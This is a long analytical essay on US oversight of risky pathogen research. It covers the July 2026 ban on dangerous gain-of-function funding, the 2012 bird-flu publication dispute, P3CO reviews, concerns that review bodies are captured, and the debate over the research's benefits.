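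Fauci had a fair reason to rely on the official category. Paul went on to claim in July that the experiments fell under the 2014 pause, and answering that charge meant checking what the pause covered. But whether NIH had complied with its definition was a separate question from whether the work was dangerous, and an official who addresses only compliance will sound evasive to anyone worried about the danger. Nicholas Evans, a philosopher who specialises in biosecurity, told Undark that the trouble with gain-of-function research is that "no one agrees on what it is".

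### How the decision moved to politicians

Few people outside the field had heard of any of this until Covid-19 and the way scientists first spoke about its origin drew attention to it. In March 2020 a letter in *The Lancet* said that scientists "overwhelmingly" concluded that the virus had come from wildlife. Major news outlets called the idea of a laboratory leak baseless, and fact-checkers labelled it misinformation. By the spring of 2021 the consensus looked much weaker, and the White House had ordered an investigation, which exposed further disagreement among experts and intelligence agencies. The early confidence came partly from a scientific community whose own work was under suspicion. It was a mistake even if the virus did come from an animal, because the evidence did not yet justify it.

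The origin of Covid-19 remains unsettled. Mills wrote in early 2025 that mainstream scientific opinion still favoured a natural source, while several federal agencies, including the CIA, favoured a laboratory with low or moderate confidence. The question has also become more political. In March 2026 the director of NIH, Jay Bhattacharya, opened a lecture series with a talk arguing that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory (*NIH hosts lecture making the case that COVID-19 came from a Chinese*, Washington Examiner, 2026). In July, *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul* (2026) accused Fauci of promoting a natural origin while privately aware of "a mountain of evidence" for a laboratory one. *Open the Files* (Harrison and Sachs, 2026) reports that Fauci, under subpoena, declined to answer more than one hundred times. It calls for an independent inquiry but adds that nobody should treat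 his silence as proof of guilt.

The government asked its biosecurity advisory board in January 2020 to review its policies, but the pandemic delayed the work by about two years. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that the pandemic had strengthened the case for overseeing a wider range of viruses, and that the board proposed broader controls. The White House issued a new policy in May 2024. It combined the dual-use rules with those for dangerous enhancements and replaced the term "gain of function", which officials considered vague, with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

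The 2024 policy covered more experiments than its predecessors, including any research on extinct viruses such as the 1918 flu. It was narrower than a 2023 proposal, though, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The policy exempted work aimed at countermeasures, such as testing antiviral drugs, as The Dispatch explained. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long argued for stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

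The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office and the National Security Advisor to revise or replace the policy. The order introduced the category "dangerous gain-of-function research", using a phrase virologists had spent a decade trying to retire. The University of Maine, quoting the order to its researchers, defined the category as research on a disease-causing agent or toxin that enhances its "pathogenicity" or increases its transmissibility.

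NIH told its grant holders to search their own work for anything that might qualify. It then cut off projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspended the rest. Forty of the suspended projects were still on hold in the summer of 2026. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, and some studied antibodies without using a pathogen directly. These details come from a report in *Science*, which appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Britschgi (2025) wrote in the magazine *Reason* that advocates of tighter rules, by contrast, were worried by September 2025 that the administration was backing away from meaningful restrictions.

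### The July 2026 policy

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It carries the date 20 July, although the White House released it on 28 July, according to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
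2. disrupting a helpful immune response, or the effectiveness of a vaccine, against the agent;
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

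An experiment qualifies if it is meant to produce one of these outcomes, produces one or has a substantial risk of producing one, and also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include trade losses for an important farm product and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The outcome about harmfulness includes creating *mirror organisms*, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules.

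These outcomes closely resemble the seven types of experiment in the 2012 policy. However, the 2012 rules applied to only 15 agents and led to a review. The new rules apply to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm, and they bar federal agencies from funding work that meets the definition, whether in the United States or abroad. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called this the first explicit prohibition and a "paradigm shift".

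Agencies can still fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that might produce one of the outcomes and serious consequences. Research falls into this category if experts in the field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but a technically possible outcome that is highly unlikely does not count. Applicants must analyse the risks and benefits and explain how they would change the experiments to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. A single "independent third-party review body" then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, though it can work faster in a declared emergency or when national security requires it.

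The federal funding agencies set up this body, so it is "third-party" only in the sense that it is separate from any one funder; it is not separate from the government. Its members are to be officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics. They must have no conflicts of interest, and the government must publish their names. In a *Wall Street Journal* article, Bhattacharya said that funding agencies would no longer mark their own homework. That is partly true, because a reviewer outside the agency will now see the proposal, but the body only makes recommendations and the agency still decides.

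Much also depends on researchers' own judgement. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project meets either definition, and the institution must certify the answer. The funding agency is supposed to check these statements. The review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of the negative ones each year, but the policy sets no minimum.

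A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Scientists who find that their work has unexpectedly become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report such a result can bring the same penalties. This is a demanding requirement because the outcomes of experiments are inherently uncertain.

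Purely computational research is exempt, even if it uses models to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the US government lists as a concern. A proposal to make the designed agent in a laboratory is covered. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and artificial intelligence. Private research is also mostly outside the ban. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report privately funded work that meets either definition, but the government only encourages other organisations to follow equivalent rules. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

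The new rules would very probably have stopped the EcoHealth grant. The hybrid experiments concerned which hosts a virus could infect, so they would at least have needed review. A separate section also bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, which include China, according to the 虎嗅网 translation.

### What was in force by December 2026

The funding ban was issued in July, before most of the system for applying it existed. One section of the policy gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue rules suited to their own work. Another gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions, which is why CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the implementation date. Agencies had 90 days to create the review body, and institutions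 have 180 days to set up their own review committees.

The suspension under the 2025 order continues until the guidance and the review body both exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, confirms this and says that flagged projects will then go through the new process. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's tracker of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still listed the policy as a future change and noted that NIH had yet to set its requirements. The tracker's latest entry is from 16 November, the day before the 120-day deadline, so it does not show whether NIH met it. Either way, the institutional committees were not due until January, and the complete system was not yet required by early December 2026.

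### Objections to the policy

ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" and that stopping this research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, welcomed the attempt to raise safety standards abroad, but told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. ASM's opposition is unsurprising because it represents the people whose grants are at stake, but it could still be right. The suspended antibody projects are the kind of research it is concerned about.

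SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, as saying the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. She also points out that scientists often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The policy tries to address this with a likelihood test, but two experts can reasonably disagree about how likely an outcome is, and only the scientist risks losing five years of funding for a wrong guess.

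Lipsitch's criticism carries particular weight because he has spent years asking for tighter rules. He liked the 2024 policy and cautiously supported the 2025 order. He told *Science* that the ways officials might apply the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The text supports this. Read literally, the seven outcomes cover much of ordinary microbiology, including some of the harmless work that Duprex and Casadevall described in 2014. The clause about serious consequences could exclude nearly all of that work or very little of it, depending on who applies the clause. According to a footnote, the possible benefits of work on medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the harm, although the introduction describes the banned research as unacceptable in any circumstance.

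### Did virologists lose because they were insular?

Mills wrote his essay shortly before the 2025 order. He expected a blanket ban and held virologists partly responsible for it. He argues that before the pandemic they never made a forceful public case for their experiments, which most people did not know existed. Instead, they debated with other specialists in journals and on government panels, and much of the argument was about how to calculate the risks. When Lipsitch presented estimates at a 2015 workshop, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu studies, replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Mills thinks no calculation could have settled how much danger a society should accept in return for knowledge. Arguing that question in public would have forced virologists to compromise, but the resulting policy might have lasted.

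Party politics is the obvious alternative explanation, and the timing supports it. The rules had tightened gradually for more than a decade under presidents of both parties, mainly through review. Within four months of Trump's return to office, the government had suspended an entire category of work and ordered a new policy. Mills accepts that partisanship and disinformation played a part, and that Americans' views on the origin of Covid-19 now follow party lines.

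Partisanship is only part of the explanation. The 2014 pause began under President Obama and ended under President Trump, so hostility to this research was not a settled Republican position before the pandemic. The government's expert board asked for broader controls in 2023. Taking the final decision away from NIH also had support in both parties. In March 2025, members of Congress introduced bills to create an independent board that would approve federal funding for high-risk research, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Paul and a Democrat, Gary Peters of Michigan, both sponsored one such proposal, the Risky Research Review Act, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

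The recombinant DNA case also counts against at least the simple form of Mills's explanation. Asilomar was insular too, yet molecular biologists kept most of their control. The largest difference is that no disaster followed that anyone could plausibly blame on recombinant DNA. Virologists had been no more secretive, but they faced a pandemic that many people suspected had started in a laboratory.

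The most likely explanation combines the two. Because virologists were insular, their definitions made sense inside NIH but sounded like excuses at a Senate hearing, and they had few allies outside the field when they needed them. The pandemic made this matter, and the 2024 election largely determined how soon the ban came and how harsh it was. Nobody can test one part of Mills's thesis, which is whether an open debate in, say, 2013 would have ended better for the virologists. The public might have accepted the research under strict conditions, or it might have asked for a ban twelve years earlier.

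## How do review bodies come to favour the research they review?

In the United States, the job of applying each definition of risky research to particular experiments went mostly to panels convened by the same departments that paid for the research. Two of these panels left enough of a record to examine: the advisory board that changed its mind about the bird flu papers in 2012, and the group that reviewed projects under the 2017 P3CO framework.

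### The bird flu reversal

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which reports through NIH, advises the US government on life-science research that could be misused. In autumn 2011 it read two manuscripts on experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*.

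The board unanimously advised against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to print the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the work, and it wanted vetted experts to have access to those details. The government accepted this advice.

The compromise failed over the winter. A World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February favoured full publication. The authors presented unpublished data there and then revised their papers. US officials concluded that they could not quickly build a system for sharing the details with selected people, if they could build one at all. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that when the board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March, its members therefore had to choose between full publication and none.

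NIH's leaders had defended the research in a newspaper article at the end of December, which the campaign group Biosafety Now criticises in *Chilled Virology*. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, NIH's director, Francis Collins, argued for publication at the March meeting, as did Fauci, whose institute, NIAID, had funded the experiments.

The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper. It backed Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, on condition that he clarify several scientific points. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. Members had heard new information about how the virus was evolving in the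 wild, which made the results look more useful for surveillance and planning vaccine stockpiles. They also worried that other countries would accuse the United States of withholding public health information.

The six dissenters read the same Fouchier manuscript but thought it contained enough information to enable misuse, and that the altered virus appeared to be as harmful as the original. They also doubted that existing surveillance networks could make much use of the findings soon. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) accepted the majority's advice on 20 April, and both papers later appeared in full.

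### Osterholm's letter and NIH's reply

One of the dissenters was Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. On 12 April he wrote a letter, which was leaked, to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board. He said that the agenda and the choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but he thought officials cared more about getting the government out of an awkward position than about weighing the risks carefully.

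Osterholm told Maher that he supported this kind of work. He had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, and his centre was one of five that NIH supported for influenza research. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against the Fouchier paper, said that Osterholm's letter made "very valid points".

Patterson answered him on 25 April. NIH at first refused to show journalists her reply, then released it in May after Congress had received a copy, according to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). CIDRAP News published the fullest summaries of the two letters, in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) and *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Osterholm's centre publishes CIDRAP News, but these reports give Patterson's side at length.

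| Osterholm's charge | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| Officials planned the agenda and speakers in a way that led to publication | NIH wanted a rigorous discussion and had no "right answer" in mind; members received a draft agenda on 21 March, and NIH found no comments from Osterholm |
| The experts who discussed whether others could repeat the work did similar research and had a stake in the decision | The board's own members are impartial experts, and they discussed this at length |
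| NIH did not invite senior flu researchers who do other kinds of work, although he had tried to have them heard | NIH received no suggestions from him |
| Nobody came from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization or the World Organisation for Animal Health to discuss surveillance | A US Department of Agriculture official and a senior World Health Organization official covered the subject |
| The classified security briefing was "useless" and ignored rogue or careless scientists | Several agencies gave the briefing, and many members found it "thorough and helpful" |
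| The board put off the real policy question until the next paper | The board's task was to judge two revised papers; the government was handling the wider question separately |

The record best supports Osterholm's claims about who attended. Patterson did not claim that either of the two animal surveillance bodies had taken part. She cited others instead, including one from the World Health Organization, whose meeting had already favoured publication. She pointed to the board's members on whether others could repeat the work and, in CIDRAP News's account, named no outside specialist without a stake in the answer.

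Such specialists did exist. Pandemic Information News' *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012) reproduces a comment from an influenza virologist who thought some outspoken colleagues were understating the risk. The virologist complained of "a rush to judgment for full publication within our own research community", but accepted that there were valid public health reasons for the research. Osterholm said many others agreed, but he was relying on his own conversations with them, so this doesn't show how common the view was.

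Whether the list of speakers was lopsided by design, as he charged, is unresolved. It may have been deliberate, or it may have arisen because the people who know most about an experiment are usually the people who do it. The two letters contradict each other on whether he proposed other experts. Only the correspondence could settle that, and outsiders cannot judge a classified briefing.

It is also uncertain whether different speakers would have changed the result. Six members heard the same presentations and voted no, and four of the other twelve would have had to join them to reverse the decision. The board's change of mind is by itself weak evidence of capture, because the manuscripts had changed and the board had new data. It is more troubling that the two sides disagreed about what a scientific paper made possible, since a disinterested specialist could have helped with that question.

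### P3CO review in practice

The board wrote in its 2012 report that officials should identify dangerous projects early, and certainly before a manuscript is ready for publication. The P3CO framework was supposed to do this by adding a special review before HHS paid for the work.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit for Congress, describes how the system worked. A programme officer at NIAID looked for proposals that might fall under the policy, and an institute committee decided which to refer. A group of HHS officials then weighed the risks and benefits and sent a recommendation back to NIAID, which made the final decision. Every project that reached the group came from NIAID, which was also the part of NIH most involved in funding and conducting such research.

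The group could review only what a funder referred, and the rule for referring was vague. It covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. One expert told the auditors that some people could take this to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". Officials at HHS and CDC agreed that the wording was subjective. NIH officials called it well defined, although NIAID had found it necessary to write its own guidance for staff, which told them to refer a project if in doubt.

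HHS kept the reviewers' names secret because, it said, staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. That is a serious reason, but GAO pointed out that HHS could have described the reviewers' qualifications without identifying them. Because HHS did not, GAO could not tell whether the group had the right expertise. HHS published descriptions of the projects it funded but not of those it turned down, and it did not explain how the group applied its criteria.

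The group reviewed four projects. According to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the HHS office that ran the process, the group approved two bird flu projects in 2018 with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. It found the enhancement work in the other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed, and NIAID did not fund that work. GAO reports instead that the group would have accepted the 2019 project with extra safeguards, and that the applicants then switched to safer methods. Either way, the group never approved a project exactly as NIAID had sent it.

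That record is stricter than critics might expect. One applicant, who spoke anonymously to Undark, found the process difficult. The applicant's team applied to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations in the Covid-19 virus, and NIH insisted on the special review over the team's objections. The review group rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Imperiale, who sat on the advisory board in 2012, said he would need to know more to judge the danger of the work, but that the review had taken too long.

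The weak point was referral. Four projects is a small number next to the 21 that NIH identified as subject to the 2014 pause. It is even smaller next to the 200 to 300 projects a year that NIH supported on the pathogens and toxins in the dual-use policy, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Neither comparison is entirely fair, because the pause covered some low-risk studies and much research on a dangerous pathogen does not enhance it. But nobody outside the funding agencies could say what the right number was. Mary Denigan-Macauley, who directed the 2023 audit, said that without a consistent definition "we don't have assurance that they're seeing all of them". Her remark appears in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns on the issue.

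The advisory board reached similar conclusions. In a preliminary draft, NSABB (2022) found that HHS had never given its funding agencies a directive on how to carry out the framework. The final draft, *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (NSABB, January 2023), warned that a definition limited to pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could miss some risky research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. It also asked for more openness about the reviews. These criticisms make it unlikely that the board simply served NIH.

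Outside experts at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) thought the board's draft still avoided the main problem, because it did not say who decides, and when, which proposals need departmental review. Auditors had advised HHS to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about the reviewers. HHS neither accepted nor rejected this advice, and by December 2025 it had not acted on either point.

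### How a reviewer becomes dependent

Neither case meets the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set for capture, mainly because nobody has shown intent. But together they show how a review body can come to rely on the people whose work it judges. This can happen in stages, and at each stage the result might also reflect honest agreement among experts.

The bias starts when the funder decides which proposals to refer for review. A funder that has already judged a project worthwhile has a reason to read the rule narrowly, and reviewers cannot object to a proposal they never see. One test would be to give outside specialists a random sample of proposals without telling them which ones NIAID had referred. If they picked out about as few as NIAID did, dangerous projects were probably just rare. If they picked out many more, the rule was failing, and if the missed projects were mostly ones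 NIAID especially wanted, capture would be a better explanation than vague wording. GAO looked closely at two funded projects and the EcoHealth grant, which is too small a sample to distinguish between these explanations.

The reviewers then get the technical advice they need from the field. Under the board's conflict-of-interest rules, members must disclose their personal, professional and financial interests, and NIH asks them to leave the room when a matter affects them, according to minutes published by NSABB (2023). These rules can reveal a grant or a consulting fee, but they are much less likely to reveal a shared belief that the research is valuable. Osterholm's complaint was also mostly about the invited speakers, who were not members. A fair test would put the same question to people with equal technical skill whose work did not depend on the answer. If they agreed, that would suggest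 that the evidence was persuading people. Osterholm's virologist disagreed with the majority, but a neutral party would have to choose the panel for the test to be fair.

Reviewers also find it harder to stop work that is already finished or under way. The bird flu experiments were finished before the board saw them. Under P3CO, the two projects that won approval had held NIH grants since 2013, while both of the later ones lost their enhancement work. This fits the idea that reviewers favour projects already under way, but four cases cannot establish it. Reviewers also have a good reason to treat finished work differently, since refusing to publish a study cannot prevent a laboratory accident during experiments that are already over. To tell the two explanations apart, several panels could judge the same experiment, with the same remaining risks, described to some as a proposal and to others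 as half complete. If the panels told it was half complete approved it more often, past investment was influencing their decisions.

Closed meetings make this difficult to check. The 2012 board had to discuss classified and unpublished material, but it published its vote and the minority's reasons, so outsiders can see where the members disagreed. The P3CO group published no dissents. The Center for Health Security proposed releasing risk assessments and dissenting views before the research starts. Published reasons would help outsiders judge whether a committee is independent, because a deferential committee would probably repeat the applicant's claims about benefits, whereas an independent one would show which claims it had checked and which it had rejected.

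Finally, the body only advises. HHS officials told the auditors that the National Security Council had left funding decisions to the funding agency alone. One submission in NIH's *Written Public Comments* (2022) called the arrangement "an inherent conflict of interest" and asked for a single independent agency, much as critics of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. The 2026 review body, which a federally funded research centre will administer, is also limited to advising.

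Advice can still carry weight if the funder follows it even when it is inconvenient. The P3CO record suggests that NIAID did this. It added the group's conditions to the two grants it funded and did not pay for the enhancement work in the other two projects. The bird flu case is more ambiguous, because the government accepted the board's first answer, found that it could not carry it out, and asked again. Nobody asked a third time after the board said yes. The revised manuscripts justified that second review, but if a funder regularly sends back only unfavourable advice, outcomes will shift towards approval even if every reviewer is honest. Finding out whether this happens would require comparing how often funders reopen refusals with how often they reopen approvals.

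## How is dangerous research presented as protection?

Reviewers deciding whether an experiment is worth its risk usually learn about its benefits from the scientists who want to do it. Virologists have argued for more than a decade that altering dangerous viruses helps protect the public from pandemics. In the 1920s American chemists made a similar argument for poison gas. This section starts with the chemists because enough time has passed to compare their claims with what happened.

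### The humane weapon

The US Army created its Chemical Warfare Service during the First World War to defend soldiers against gas and to make gas weapons. After the war most Americans wanted to get rid of both the weapons and the service, as Faith (2010) recounts in *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government*. General Amos Fries, who led the service, organised a group of former officers to lobby Congress and write for newspapers and chemical industry journals.

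In his October 1919 article "The Humanity of Poison Gas", Fries proposed judging a weapon by the percentage of injured people who died. Gas did well on that measure. The Army's Surgeon General counted 70,552 gassed American soldiers, of whom 1,221 died, or less than 2 per cent. Faith calls these the best figures available but points out that they came from field hospitals and so left out men who died on the battlefield. British interviews with German prisoners in 1917 suggested that gas had sometimes killed a quarter or more of the soldiers it injured.

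Better records would not have settled the question, because a death rate among soldiers does not measure pain. In 1922 Major A. Reid Moir wrote in the *New York Times* that gas was "not far from 'hellish'". The death rate also leaves out people who have not yet been attacked. In *Can We Outlaw Poison Gas?* (1927), the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom accepted that being gassed was not necessarily worse than being shot, but objected that aircraft would spray gas on whole cities, exposing far more people, including the most helpless.

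The service also looked for peacetime uses. It developed insecticides that worked and a barnacle-proof paint that didn't. Its doctors noticed that workers in a chlorine plant seemed to catch less influenza than other staff, so they exposed patients to low doses of chlorine and reported that it cured lung infections. In May 1924 President Coolidge sat in a gas chamber for 45 minutes to treat a cold, and an aide told reporters he felt much better. The service also gassed 23 senators and 146 members of the House. Fries admitted that nobody had kept accurate records, but said most of those treated had recovered. The University of Minnesota then compared patients who had breathed chlorine with patients who had not, and found that both groups recovered at the same speed.

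Civilian chemists joined the campaign. W. Lee Lewis called gas the "most economical and humane weapon yet devised", according to Literary Digest's *'Viper' Weapons* (1921). Professor Zanetti of Columbia University, a former officer in the service, made the more serious argument that a hostile country could secretly stockpile gas in a remote factory. He wrote that knowing both sides could retaliate would prevent a gas war better than any treaty. The Louisville *Courier-Journal* found it natural that Fries favoured gas, but thought his view was "narrowed by his occupation". General Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France, wanted countries to give up gas.

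In June 1925 the United States signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. That August more than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society adopted resolutions against it. According to the Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925), they called the ban itself a menace to humanity, said it would mean a return to "the old butchery", and complained that it would hamper defence research.

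The society lobbied the Senate, and in December 1926 the treaty's supporters withdrew it without a vote. The New Atlantis credits the chemists, but veterans' organisations also sent petitions, and the Senate took almost eighteen months to begin its debate, which gave opponents time to organise. The society did not reverse its position until 1970, as its president, Alan Nixon (1973), told the Senate. The United States ratified the treaty in 1975.

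### Forecasting a pandemic

Virologists have a better case than the chemists had, since they want to prevent disease rather than build weapons. Flu viruses mutate constantly, and most of the changes do not matter. If researchers learn which mutations would let a bird virus spread between mammals, health officials can look for them in samples from farms and hospitals and start work on a vaccine before a pandemic begins. In Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024), Matthew Aliota, a virologist at the University of Minnesota, says that the alternative is to wait until the more dangerous strains are already common.

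People with no obvious stake in virology grants make this argument too. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argues that "completely ending funding for gain-of-function studies undermines our primary defense". He overstates the July 2026 ban, which covers only work that officials class as dangerous.

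Supporters can point to some practical use of the 2012 bird flu experiments. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups found different mutations, but the important ones all affected the same protein. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that researchers now check that protein whenever a new H5N1 virus appears. Viruses with such mutations get priority for vaccine development and risk assessment. Imperiale, Howard and Casadevall write in *The Silver Lining in Gain-of-Function Experiments with Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* that such experiments have also shown what it takes to optimise virus strains for vaccine production.

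Sceptics doubt that this research offers much protection. Wain-Hobson (2013) wrote in *Pandemic influenza viruses* that the work would not help anyone predict a pandemic or develop more effective vaccines. It was early to judge, only a year after the papers appeared, but nine years later *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022) still found that the benefits to society "have not been adequately verified".

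The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argues that the benefits might be small because viruses in the wild face different pressures from those in a laboratory, and so may evolve differently. He told Undark that the 2012 research produced no new information useful for developing countermeasures against H5N1 in people. Sutton's partial answer is that if different mutations have a similar effect on the same protein, officials can watch the protein without knowing exactly which mutation will come next. But this also suggests that much of the practical value lay in one fairly general finding, which weakens the case for repeating such experiments.

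In 2024 H5N1 appeared in US dairy cattle for the first time, and by December it had infected more than 60 people in the country, most of them farm workers. If the surveillance argument is right, the 2012 findings should have helped in this outbreak. They did give scientists something to look for in each new sample, but the responses that Undark describes did not depend on them. The Department of Agriculture ordered testing of the nation's milk, and Michael Imperiale, who has defended the research for years, suggested that health authorities might stockpile H5N1 vaccine.

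The evidence from the outbreak's first year supports the modest claim that the findings help experts decide which viruses to worry about. It does not show that the findings led to an earlier vaccine or prevented an infection. Showing that would require comparing surveillance with and without the findings, much as the Minnesota researchers did with chlorine, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that now.

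### Could safer research do the same job?

Sutton's work on another bird flu, H7N9, shows what scientists can lose by switching to a safer experiment. In 2018 he proposed testing whether certain mutations made the virus more transmissible. His proposal was rejected after a three-year review. NIH let him use only a weakened strain, which he studied in dishes rather than in live animals. He found mutations that changed the virus, but he still does not know whether they would help it spread, which he told Undark is "the piece that's missing."

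Sutton is right that the weakened strain did not answer his question, but critics of the research apply a different test. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Galvani take it from the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the Nazi doctors' trial. Under the code, an experiment that endangers human life must offer benefits that outweigh the danger and that no safer method could achieve. In *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014), a reply to Fouchier and Kawaoka, Lipsitch and Galvani argued that there were safer and better ways to study how flu spreads and how to control it.

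Whether a risky experiment seems replaceable depends on how its benefit is defined. Almost every experiment is irreplaceable if the benefit is the answer to one scientific question, because no other experiment answers exactly that question. But if the benefit is fewer deaths from influenza, the experiment has to be weighed against everything else that reduces those deaths. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, argued that the 2017 P3CO framework overlooked how different experiments can serve the same values. H7N9 caused nearly 1,600 confirmed cases and about 600 deaths between 2013 and 2017. It faded after China began vaccinating chickens, a year before Sutton made his proposal.

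The two sides agree more in principle than their public quarrel suggests. Lipsitch accepts that experiments that make viruses more dangerous can be justifiable when a virus is already infecting millions of people a day and researchers need to know how it escapes immunity. Casadevall, one of the field's best-known defenders, would allow them only if the information is "critical for humanity" and the work is safe, as he said in Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025). Imperiale thinks researchers should ask whether they need to do such an experiment, and says the rarity of these experiments suggests the answer is usually no. The two sides disagree more about particular experiments and who should judge them.

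### Nature's experiments, and knowledge for its own sake

Another argument is that the changes these experiments produce can arise in nature anyway. Each time H5N1 infects a person, it has another chance to adapt to people, and it has already reached foxes, minks and seals. Aliota found that Zika virus could become deadlier in laboratory mice, and says that viruses with the mutations responsible already exist in the wild. On this view, stopping the research would not reduce the danger and would only keep people from learning about it.

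This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only laboratories produce dangerous viruses, but a laboratory escape would still add to the risk from nature. The reply also fits poorly with Lipsitch's point about evolution in the wild. The findings are useful if nature follows the same path as the laboratory, but field sampling might then discover the mutations too. If nature follows a different path, the findings predict less, and the laboratory may have made a virus that would never otherwise have existed. Supporters can answer that sampling finds a mutation only after a virus has acquired it, and doesn't by itself reveal what the mutation does. Experiments do have this advantage, but it is largest where laboratory results predict what happens in nature, and nobody knows in advance how well they will.

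The last argument does not depend on practical results. In a 2014 paper, Casadevall, the philosopher Don Howard and Imperiale argued that any tally of benefits should include the knowledge itself, although it is almost impossible to quantify. As quoted in The New Atlantis, they thought the benefits might then be "so great as to warrant our risking more than we otherwise might". Ronald Atlas of the University of Louisville told a workshop on gain-of-function research that the benefits of basic research often come late and by accident, so nobody can specify them at the start. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) summarises his remarks.

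The history of biology partly supports researchers who defend this work. *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* (Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale, 2023) describes how scientists used gain-of-function methods to establish that genes consist of DNA, study the genes involved in cancer, and give cells the ability to make insulin. A reviewer who required scientists to identify practical benefits beforehand might have rejected some of this work.

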